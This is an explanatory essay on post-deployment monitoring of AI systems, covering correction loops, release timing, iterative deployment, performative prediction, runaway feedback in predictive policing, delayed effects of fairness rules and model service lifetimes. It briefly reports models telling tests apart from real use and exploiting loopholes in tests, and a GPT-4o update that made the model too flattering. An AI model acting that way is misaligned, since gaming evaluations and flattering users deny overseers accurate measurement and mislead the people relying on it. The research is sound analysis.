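# Post-deployment monitoring and correction: can AI systems be fitted to their social settings through live use?

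## What fit means and how a correction loop works

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial real use. It aims to catch faults that testing missed so that the system's developers or operators can correct them. Some of these faults are plain errors. Others are harder to name because the system does everything its developers tested it for but still doesn't suit the setting where it is used.

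A hypothetical school buys a tutoring program. In tests, the program explains fractions correctly and spots most of the pupils' mistakes. In class, it needs ten minutes of a forty-minute lesson to work out what a pupil has misunderstood through typed questions, and the teacher cannot see what it has told anyone. By the second month, nobody opens it. Pupils in at least one trial of a real AI tutor also seldom used it.

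In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of the variables it used was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That variable is very informative in old records but useless at the bedside, where the tool is supposed to warn physicians before they prescribe. A more careful test could have caught this modelling error. But how many false alerts a ward can handle depends on its staffing and habits, which a test set doesn't include.

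Fit is how well a system's behaviour suits the people, routines and rules of the setting where it is used, and misfit is a lack of fit.

### Why fit does not belong to the model alone

It is tempting to treat fit as one more property of a model, like its accuracy, that a good enough test would reveal. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give a short argument against this. Their subject is alignment, the agreement between a system's behaviour and what people want from it, but the argument applies to fit unchanged. They write the behaviour of a system in use as

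B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), S is the scaffolding around the model (its prompt, memory, interface and tools) and C is the context, meaning the users, the task and whoever oversees the work. Now suppose two clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to it and returns the first answer. The other obliges the model to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Asked about a drug interaction, the two systems behave differently, and the weights are identical. So no test of M alone can tell the clinics apart.

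The formula is only a schema. Nobody has estimated f, and the formula doesn't show how much each part contributes. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that model tests still have value, since a model that gets drug interactions wrong will not suit any clinic. But they also show that the usual tests cover little of the other parts of fit. Two coders reviewed eleven well-known benchmarks (standard test sets) and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user to check it.

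Responsibility for the three terms is split. The provider, which builds or supplies the model, controls M. The deployer, which puts the model to use in a product or an institution, usually controls much of S and has some influence over C. C can also change on its own. For example, a new syllabus can spoil the fit of a tutoring program that nobody has changed. This is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, users or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable.

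### The steps of the loop

A correction loop is the series of steps from an effect in the world to a changed system in use. For the tutoring program, it would run as follows.

| Step | In the school | Who controls it | What can delay it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | Pupils abandon the program, or lean on it and learn less | Nobody fully | Some effects take a school year or more to form |
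| Signal | Log-ins fall, a teacher complains, exam marks drop | Users and deployer; the provider for usage logs | Exams come once a year; people who give up rarely write in |
| Detection | Somebody notices the pattern and takes it seriously | Whoever holds the data | Small numbers, noise, nobody assigned to look |
| Diagnosis | Somebody works out whether the model, the prompt or the timetable is at fault | Provider and deployer, each with half the picture | Privacy rules; no comparison group |
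| Repair | The provider retrains the model, or the school changes the lesson | Provider for M, deployer for most of S and C | Cost; fixes that break something else |
| Release | The changed system goes live | Provider, sometimes a regulator | Safety review, approval, gradual rollout |
| Uptake | Teachers and pupils use the changed system | Deployer and users | Contracts, staff training, lost trust |

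Correction is difficult where information has to pass between organisations. A provider may see log-ins collapse in a thousand schools without ever seeing an exam mark, while each school has its own marks but doesn't know that the others have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit and unwritten, and that privacy concerns limit what it will share with an AI company. They conclude that learning from use has to happen separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Many workplaces may have little or no correction loop. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025), a commentary on why AI projects stall, describes feedback loops as often missing or informal, with users left to judge the outputs and manage the errors themselves.

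Repairs also differ greatly in speed. A deployer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, while retraining a model may take months. The quickest repair is often a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. It needs hardly any diagnosis beyond knowing that the old version was better. In 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. But a rollback helps only when the fault is new, so it can't fix the tutoring program if every version has been too slow for a forty-minute lesson.

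### The timing condition

A version's time in service runs from its release to the day users can no longer reach it. Call this L. A version can be corrected from its own evidence only if

t(detection) + t(diagnosis) + t(repair) < L

with detection counted from the day of release, so that it includes the wait for the effect to happen, and with repair counted up to the day the fix goes live. Most of the detection time is often feedback delay, the time from a system's effect on people to usable evidence of that effect.

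Suppose the tutoring program stays in service for twelve months. If it is unpopular, a fall in log-ins shows after three weeks. The provider takes two weeks to find the cause and four to repair it, so the school has a better program for the remaining ten months. Now suppose pupils use the program happily but learn less. The exam results arrive after ten months, and the provider needs two more months to diagnose the problem and one to repair it. The repair is ready after thirteen months, when that version is no longer in use. The provider is equally diligent in both cases, but it can correct only the unpopular program in time.

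L differs from the deployment cycle, the time from one version's release to its replacement by the next. A provider may release a new version every three months and keep the old ones running for two years. A deployer who stays on an old version still has a chance of getting it fixed, though the provider may no longer want to fix it. That chance ends when the model is retired, meaning permanently withdrawn from the service.

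Evidence that comes too late to improve the version it was gathered on can still help later versions, to the extent that it holds for them. This extent is its carry-over, and it depends on what the finding is about. Some findings are facts about C, such as that lessons last forty minutes or that teachers want to see what the program told a pupil, and these will be just as true for the next model. The model's habit of giving away the answer when a pupil asks three times is a fact about M, and retraining may remove it or make it worse. A finding about how a prompt works on a model lies in between, and some evidence suggests that such findings transfer poorly between models. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four kinds of scaffolding on three leading models, with 180 transcripts in all. The prompt that asked for help with checking answers raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable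 effect on another. The study compared different models, not successive versions of one, so the result is only suggestive about what carries over between versions.

Losses may also compound. If four fifths of a study's findings survived each replacement, about half would survive three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The four fifths is an invented figure, and the real one could be far higher or lower. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

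### Two complaints in one

"The cycles are too short" can mean that versions are replaced before the evidence about them arrives, or that institutions cannot adapt between one version and the next. People tend to confuse these two separate problems. Even if perfect evidence about every model were available on the day of release, a welfare office that needs eighteen months to rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff could not keep up with a model that changed every six. An office that could adapt overnight would still not know whether its decisions were making claimants worse off until enough time had passed for the harm to appear.

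The problems also need different solutions. Lengthening a six-month cycle to twelve months would help teachers by giving their school a full year with one tool. But a five-year study of reading ability would still finish four years after the tool had changed.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive versions so that developers and society learn from real use. It is meant to give developers evidence and to give society time to learn.

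OpenAI traces the policy to GPT-2, a text-generating model that it announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the company released the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to about 1.5 billion. Between stages, its staff watched public forums for misuse, and four outside institutions studied the model under agreement. The staff deliberately carried over what they learned from the smaller models to their decisions about the larger ones. In the forums they found talk of misuse but no direct misuse, and they admitted that states and other skilled groups would be hard to observe.

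This is an encouraging but narrow test of the method. Monitors were looking for deliberate misuse, some of which becomes public within months, and were not checking whether GPT-2 suited anyone's workplace. OpenAI also did not fully control the pace. Other developers had released larger models by the last stage, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, first author of the GPT-2 report, writes that there is no standard interval between stages and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A leak can also cut a stage short, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

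OpenAI set out the full policy later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which argued for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" on the way to AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult. Releasing weaker systems first, it argued, would let people find out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low" and leave society with fewer things it has only one chance to get right. This is the best argument for the policy, and it does not depend on the loop being fast, since even slow learning from a weak system may be better than meeting a strong one with no experience.

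People outside the company have made the case as well. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues observe that wide release shows developers uses they could not have tested or even imagined, and that releasing in stages gives societies notice to strengthen vulnerable institutions. They also say that responsible deployment may require restricted access where misuse could do severe harm. Critics such as Gary Marcus of New York University drew a stronger conclusion from the same risks. Vox's *OpenAI wants to build systems smarter than us* (2023) contrasts OpenAI's reasoning with his view that companies should slow the deployment of powerful systems because nobody had prepared for the consequences.

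OpenAI has since become somewhat more cautious, but it still supports iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (April 2026), called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced but counted iterative deployment among the most important things the company had worked out. He also wrote that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time", and that deployment was not meant to be the only safety strategy. By September he was arguing that earlier safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, and that attention had to shift to how models are developed. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe, before some training runs. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that in November the company proposed that developers be required to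 show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

These changes address concerns about dangerous models more than concerns about misfit. The pauses are also short compared with the time needed to gather social evidence. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may be enough to find a security hole, but no school could use a model for a full term in that time.

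### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the release date matters so much. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from diffusion, the social process by which use spreads, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Diffusion is slow because people must change their habits and organisations their structure. Their historical model is electricity, from which factories gained little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came only when owners redesigned the whole factory layout and changed how they hired and trained workers.

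If that is right, the complaint about institutions is much weaker. Most institutions will not adopt any new version quickly, so their ways of working will not change every few months even if the versions do. Somebody can reject a system at many points between the laboratory and the ward, and a provider can fix a misfit in the first ten hospitals before the next thousand sign up.

Researchers disagree about how slowly AI is diffusing. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In a 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not diffusion, which depends on how much people use a capability and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them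 on a given day. Later surveys partly support both sides. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of respondents reported using generative AI by May 2026, but only a quarter of users did so daily. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and 57% of those used it in three business functions or fewer. Consumer chatbots have spread fast and institutional use has spread slowly, so the slow-diffusion argument applies better to hospitals than to teenagers using chatbots on their phones.

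Slow diffusion also helps less with gathering evidence than with adaptation. If a hospital takes three years to build its routines around a system, the effects of those routines cannot appear sooner, and by then the original model may be long retired. In their follow-up to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say the social impact of AI three to five years ahead would be unpredictable even if capabilities stood still. They also concede that instant deployment has removed a buffer that users of earlier technologies had. They recommend resilience, the capacity to respond quickly to harms that nobody predicted.

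### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and daily life depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century judged the motor car's most serious problem to be dust from untarred roads, which was the harm it could see at the time.

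Collingridge's answer to this problem was for decision-makers to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct, so that mistakes are found early and easily undone. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. Software that its provider replaces every few months seems to fit his advice, and advocates of iterative deployment can cite him for that reason. But the model may be the least entrenched part of the arrangement. A school that has dismissed its human tutors, or a welfare office that has lost the staff who knew how to decide a case by hand, does not get them back when the next version arrives.

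The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" close to Collingridge's. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The emphasis differs slightly from Collingridge's. He worried that technology would become hard to change during a delay, whereas the difficulty here is that AI systems keep changing while people collect evidence about them. Governance has not kept up either. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

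The report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves subjects such as bias and privacy to other assessments, so it omits much everyday misfit. But Bengio and colleagues judge that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Less reliable tests leave more misfit to be discovered in live use, where evidence comes slowly.

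## What theory says about delayed feedback

Evidence from live use can be misleading as well as late, because the system changes the people who supply the evidence. A bank that rates an applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The default then appears to confirm the rating. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

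Most of the theory concerns simple predictive models, such as credit scores. It is relevant to correction because it covers the simplest correction loop, in which a developer deploys a model, collects new data, retrains the model on that data and deploys it again.

### Stable models and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with D(θ), the population that exists once people have responded to the model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss (its error score, written ℓ) on the population that it brings about:

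PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the population that this model has produced. Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model, so a developer who looks only at live data has no reason to change it.

The stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the coin. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time, which matches how often the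 coin lands heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Although the optimal model is overconfident, its average error is slightly lower because its more extreme prediction pushes the coin further toward heads, which makes the coin easier to predict. "Optimal" here means best for the modeller, and neither definition covers whether the person being predicted, such as a borrower, is better off.

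### When retraining settles

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities.

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the population can shift for each unit of change in the model. (Formally, the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.)
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change.
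- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from that stable model by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose a lender predicts a default rate of θ per cent. Four per cent of borrowers would default anyway, and each percentage point in the prediction adds ε points to the actual rate by raising interest charges, so the actual rate is 4 + εθ. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. Each time the lender retrains, its new prediction is the default rate it has just observed.

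| Prediction (%) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε = 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.75 | settles at 8 |
| ε = 1.2 | 4 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 21.5 | 29.8 | keeps rising |

In the case that settles, the lender ends up predicting an 8% default rate, and 8% of borrowers default, so comparing predictions with outcomes reveals no error. But half of those borrowers default because of the prediction. A chatbot trained on users' ratings could similarly settle on answers its users have learned to like.

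When the population responds weakly, stable and optimal models lie close together, and Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them has a bound that shrinks with ε. The bound is looser for stronger responses. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a toy example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, a range that satisfies the convergence condition. The paper also gives a more familiar example of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which a student may stop studying for an exam that a model predicts they will fail.

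The condition also rules out sudden jumps in how people respond. In one counterexample, the outcome is 1 when θ is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps occur in practice because institutions act on cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can get extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

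Two results from 2026 relax the condition, with drawbacks. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even under strong feedback if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and the developer adds a large enough penalty on big predictions. In the lender's runaway case, a penalty that halves each new prediction makes the predictions settle at 5%, while actual defaults run at 10%. The predictions are therefore stable but inaccurate, which may be enough for ranking videos by quality (if the feedback is equally strong for all of them) but not for pricing loans.

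Hardt also shows how to shorten the process. In the ε = 0.5 row, the first two changes are 2 points and 1 point. The ratio of the second to the first is the strength of the feedback, 0.5, so after three versions the lender can calculate the stable value of 8%. This shortcut fails if the economy changes between releases, because the ratio then reflects that drift as well as the model's influence.

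Farina and Perdomo drop all assumptions about how people respond. They use no-regret algorithms, learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer runs one and then picks at random among all the versions it has produced, the resulting mixture is stable. The result extends to populations that react to the whole history of past models. But using the mixture would require keeping old versions in service. Stability is also still only a comparison on the data that these versions produced, so it can't show whether another model would have produced a better population.

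### Populations that respond slowly

In the basic theory people respond to each model at once and forget the previous ones. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next population depend on the current population as well as on the model. The condition for retraining to settle becomes stricter:

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

With β = γ, this lowers the permitted sensitivity from 1 to 1/2. For example, suppose the lender's borrowers have a memory, so that the default rate is 4 + ε × (last round's rate) + ε × (prediction). At ε = 0.6, the predictions would settle at 10% without this memory. With it, each round's defaults affect the next round's rate twice, once through the borrowers' own history and once through the retrained model, and the predictions keep rising, from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and so on, as in the second row of the table.

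Brown and colleagues used a simulated credit market to test whether developers should wait for people to adapt before retraining. The market had three groups, each a copy of the records of 18,357 people. The first group responded to the current model, the second to the one before it, and the third to the one before that. One lender retrained every round and another every third round, when all the groups had caught up. The lender that waited needed fewer retrainings in two of the three settings, but the lender that retrained every round settled sooner in all three. Waiting didn't clearly help the slower groups. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest under both schedules.

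This is some evidence against the simple view that frequent retraining is the problem, but its scope is narrow. People in the simulation respond after a delay, but the lender sees everyone's behaviour immediately. Brown and colleagues also concede that an institution has no clear way to verify how sensitive a real population is. They offer their theorems only as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the response is mild enough.

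There is less theory on how often to release a model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study retraining when the model causes only part of the change in the data and the rest comes from outside. If the outside part stays fixed, their bound on how badly retraining can perform shrinks as the model's share of the change falls. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether their guarantees still hold when a developer updates the model many times between releases.

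### Data that confirm the model

In the cases so far, the developer sees data from the whole population, but often the system also determines which data are collected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that sends police patrols to the areas where past records show the most crime. Officers discover crime only where they go, and their discoveries become the next day's training data.

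The model is an urn of red balls, which stand for recorded crimes in area A, and black balls, which stand for those in area B. Each morning the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records and early luck, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. When an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%.

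That last result describes a distant limit. B's lead reinforces itself, but extremely slowly when the rates are this close. If A and B started with equal records and luck played no part, A's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their starting number before B received nine tenths of the patrols. The lead grows much faster when the gap between the rates is larger or old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with figures for drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California, and gave each old record a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn came to send virtually every patrol to the first area, whose correct share was 56.7%.

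Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where the officers are. If the police give them the same weight as officers' discoveries in the 10-versus-11 case, B gets about 54% of patrols under the study's formula, against 52% of the crime. The error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

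The paper also proposes a repair. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police should discard 90% of the discoveries made there before retraining, and 10% of those from the other area. In the urn model, this recovers the true crime rates. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing product, it moved the predictions to around the right level, though they stayed noisy. Adding more data without this correction would only have strengthened the error. The repair doesn't require changes to the software, but it does require a record of where the system sent people as well as what they found.

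Pilot studies can mislead for a related reason. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a worst case, an "empirical echo chamber", in which people in the sample respond in ways that make a model's predictions come true, while the wider population responds in ways that make them false. The model then does worse at full scale than the pilot suggested. According to the same paper, repeated deployments to a sample can still help to estimate how the wider population will shift.

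### Rules whose effects come later

A rule can meet its target on the first day and do harm a year later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined this for rules meant to make lending fairer. In their model a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. If ρ is the chance that a borrower repays, the expected change in score is

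Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain from repayment and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for default. The effect on a group is the sum of these changes over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group.

In an invented example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 75%. A disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 95% chance of repaying, 30 have an 80% chance and 50 have a 60% chance. Lending to the safest 20 raises the group's average score by an expected 8 points, and lending to the safest 50 raises it by 11. But lending to 80 raises it by only 2, and lending to all 100 lowers it by 4.

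One common fairness rule requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. Liu and colleagues prove that, depending on how high that rate is, the rule can help the poorer group, help it less than an unconstrained bank would, or leave it worse off than before. They also prove that, under a mild assumption, the unconstrained bank never lowers the group's average. An alternative rule, which equalises lending only among people who would repay, can also help or harm the group, but in some settings it avoids a decline that equal lending rates would cause.

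An auditor can check lending rates on the day the rule takes effect, but the damage appears only as borrowers repay or default, and by then the bank may have changed the rule. Liu and colleagues limit their analysis to a single round partly because designers usually know when they will next evaluate and redesign a system, and partly because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lending rule.

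These results are not a general case against fairness rules. The model assumes that a refused applicant loses nothing, and Liu and colleagues find that the rules do harm in fewer situations if the bank underestimates how reliably the poorer group repays. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reach a nearly opposite result in a related model. They ask when a policy that looks best on old data does worse than a fairer one, after each has changed the population it is applied to. If fairness means improving the worse-off group's position without cutting anyone's acceptance rate, the fairer policy does better whenever acceptance leaves borderline applicants from that group in a state that costs the lender less than the state refusal would leave them in. A loan that pays for training could have this effect.

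Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's predictions can become more accurate after deployment because applicants have become less creditworthy. Outcomes are easier to predict for people who are almost certain to default. Anyone monitoring such a system therefore cannot treat rising accuracy as proof that borrowers are doing well.

### An illustration of delay

In the simulation by Brown and colleagues, retraining took longer to settle when responses were slow, but it still settled because it recomputes the whole model from the latest data. Developers often instead adjust the existing system in proportion to the fault they have observed. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, treats the governance of AI as this kind of control, with monitoring as the sensor and interventions as the inputs. Such a controller can keep correcting a fault that is already gone if its evidence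 is old.

The following is an illustration, not a model of any real product. Let x be the gap between how much help a tutoring program gives and how much would suit its pupils. Positive values mean too much help. With each release the developer corrects a fraction k of the gap as it stood d releases ago:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Suppose the gap has stood at 10 for some time and k is 0.8. With no delay, the gap falls to 2, then 0.4, and soon vanishes. With a delay of one release, it also falls to 2, but the developer is still reacting to the old gap of 10 and overshoots to −6 and then −7.6, so the program now gives too little help. These swings eventually die out. With a delay of two releases, the swings grow until the gap reaches −15.6 and later +21.5, which makes the program worse than if the developer had made no changes.

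The gap settles only if k lies between 0 and 2cos(πd/(2d+1)). This upper limit is 2 for d = 0, 1 for d = 1, 0.62 for d = 2 and 0.24 for d = 6. Just below the limit, the gap swings for a long time before it settles. With d = 1, the developer would have to keep k at or below 0.25 to avoid any overshoot.

The delay d is counted in releases. If exam results take twelve months to arrive, a developer who releases more often has a larger d, and therefore a smaller k, but also more chances to correct. So the figures do not show that frequent releases make correction weaker overall.

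| Time between releases | Delay d, in releases | Upper limit on k per release | Upper limit on total correction per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 2 months | 6 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.13 | 1.51 |

The last column multiplies k by the number of releases in a year. More frequent releases need smaller steps, but the total correction possible in a year rises slightly, towards a ceiling of π/2, or about 1.57. No release schedule can exceed that ceiling while the evidence takes a year to arrive. If the evidence arrived in six months, the ceiling would double.

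This analysis assumes one measure, a fixed target and a linear response, so that twice the adjustment has twice the effect. It also assumes that each correction carries over fully to the next version, which is doubtful when a provider replaces the underlying model. However, the developer in this analysis does not account for corrections already released. A developer who kept track of them and could predict their effects would not correct the same fault twice and could safely move faster.

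The assumption that the target stays fixed may be the weakest. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a "performative target shift", in which using AI changes the preferences and values by which people judge it. Pupils who have spent a year with an AI tutor that gives a lot of help may come to expect that much, and so may their teachers. The measured gap would then shrink even though the program had not changed, and it would be hard to say whether the fit had improved.

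### Rare harms and slow harms

Large numbers of users do speed up one kind of detection, which is seeing the first case of a rare harm. If a harm affects each user independently with probability p, the chance that none of n users is affected is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case therefore requires about 30,000 users if the harm affects one in 10,000, and about three million if it affects one in a million. A popular chatbot may pass both numbers within a day of release, whereas a trial with 500 volunteers would probably miss both harms.

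The rule gives the number of users needed for a case to occur, and recognising one may take many more. If only one affected person in a hundred complains, and the provider sees only complaints, the 30,000 becomes three million. A single case is informative only when the harm can be clearly traced to the system. A chatbot that recommends a poisonous mushroom is plainly at fault, but a pupil who fails an exam after using a tutoring program might have failed anyway. To detect that kind of harm, the school needs a comparison group.

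Adding more users does not speed up the detection of a harm that takes months of exposure to develop. For a sudden harm that is as likely on the first day of use as on the hundredth, monitoring a million people for one day reveals about as much as monitoring 10,000 people for a hundred days. But if pupils lose the habit of working things out only after ten months of easy answers, monitoring a million pupils in their first week will not reveal that loss.

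Harm that begins immediately can still take years to discover. In *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) note that people relatively often uncover biases in AI systems only several years after deployment, and cite cases from criminal justice, healthcare and mortgage lending. A biased risk score is biased from its first day, and someone with the right records could in principle detect the bias within weeks. Better access to data would shorten the delay in such cases, but it could not have done so for the pupils.

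Some harms are both rare and slow to appear. If a harm affects one pupil in 10,000, and only after ten months, about 30,000 pupils must keep using the program for ten months before a case is likely to appear. If the provider moves everyone to a new version every two months, each of those pupils will have used five versions by then.

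## How long models last and how long studies take

How long people can use a version of a model depends largely on how they access it. Someone who uses a chatbot on its provider's website gets whichever versions the provider currently offers there. A deployer who builds a product on the provider's API (application programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model) can usually pick a version and keep it until the provider retires it.

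### Time in service

The table lists eight models and their time in service. Most of the dates come from the providers' lists, chiefly OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. The selection shows the range and is not a representative sample.

| Model | Reached through | Released | Withdrawn | Time in service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | OpenAI's API | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
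| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's API | June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google's API | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | Google Cloud | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 months |
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google's API | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | under 4 months |
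| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google's API | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |

The repair to the tutoring program described earlier, which pupils liked but learned less from, took thirteen months. It could have reached a program built on one of the 16-month models just in time if the school had started using that model on the day of its release, but it would have come too late for a program that followed ChatGPT's versions.

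The shortest-lived model in the table, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was a generally available model, meaning one Google had declared ready for ordinary commercial use, rather than a trial version. Since 8 October, according to Google's release notes, requests for it have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer's software therefore keeps working when the model behind it changes, and a deployer who doesn't read the notes may first hear of the change from users. According to the same notes, Google released versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 of Flash on 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, so the last two deployment cycles lasted about three weeks each.

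The same model can also last much longer on one service than on another. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT after four months, but OpenAI will keep it in the API until April 2027. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's retirement date for it. Microsoft automatically moved its standard customers to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users have configured in ChatGPT for a particular purpose, also move to the closest current equivalent when their model is retired.

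Even a version that stays in service may change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at its two lower settings and, by mistake, at a higher one. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. Anyone who tested that higher setting in both January and March would have tested different systems under the same name.

### Notice periods

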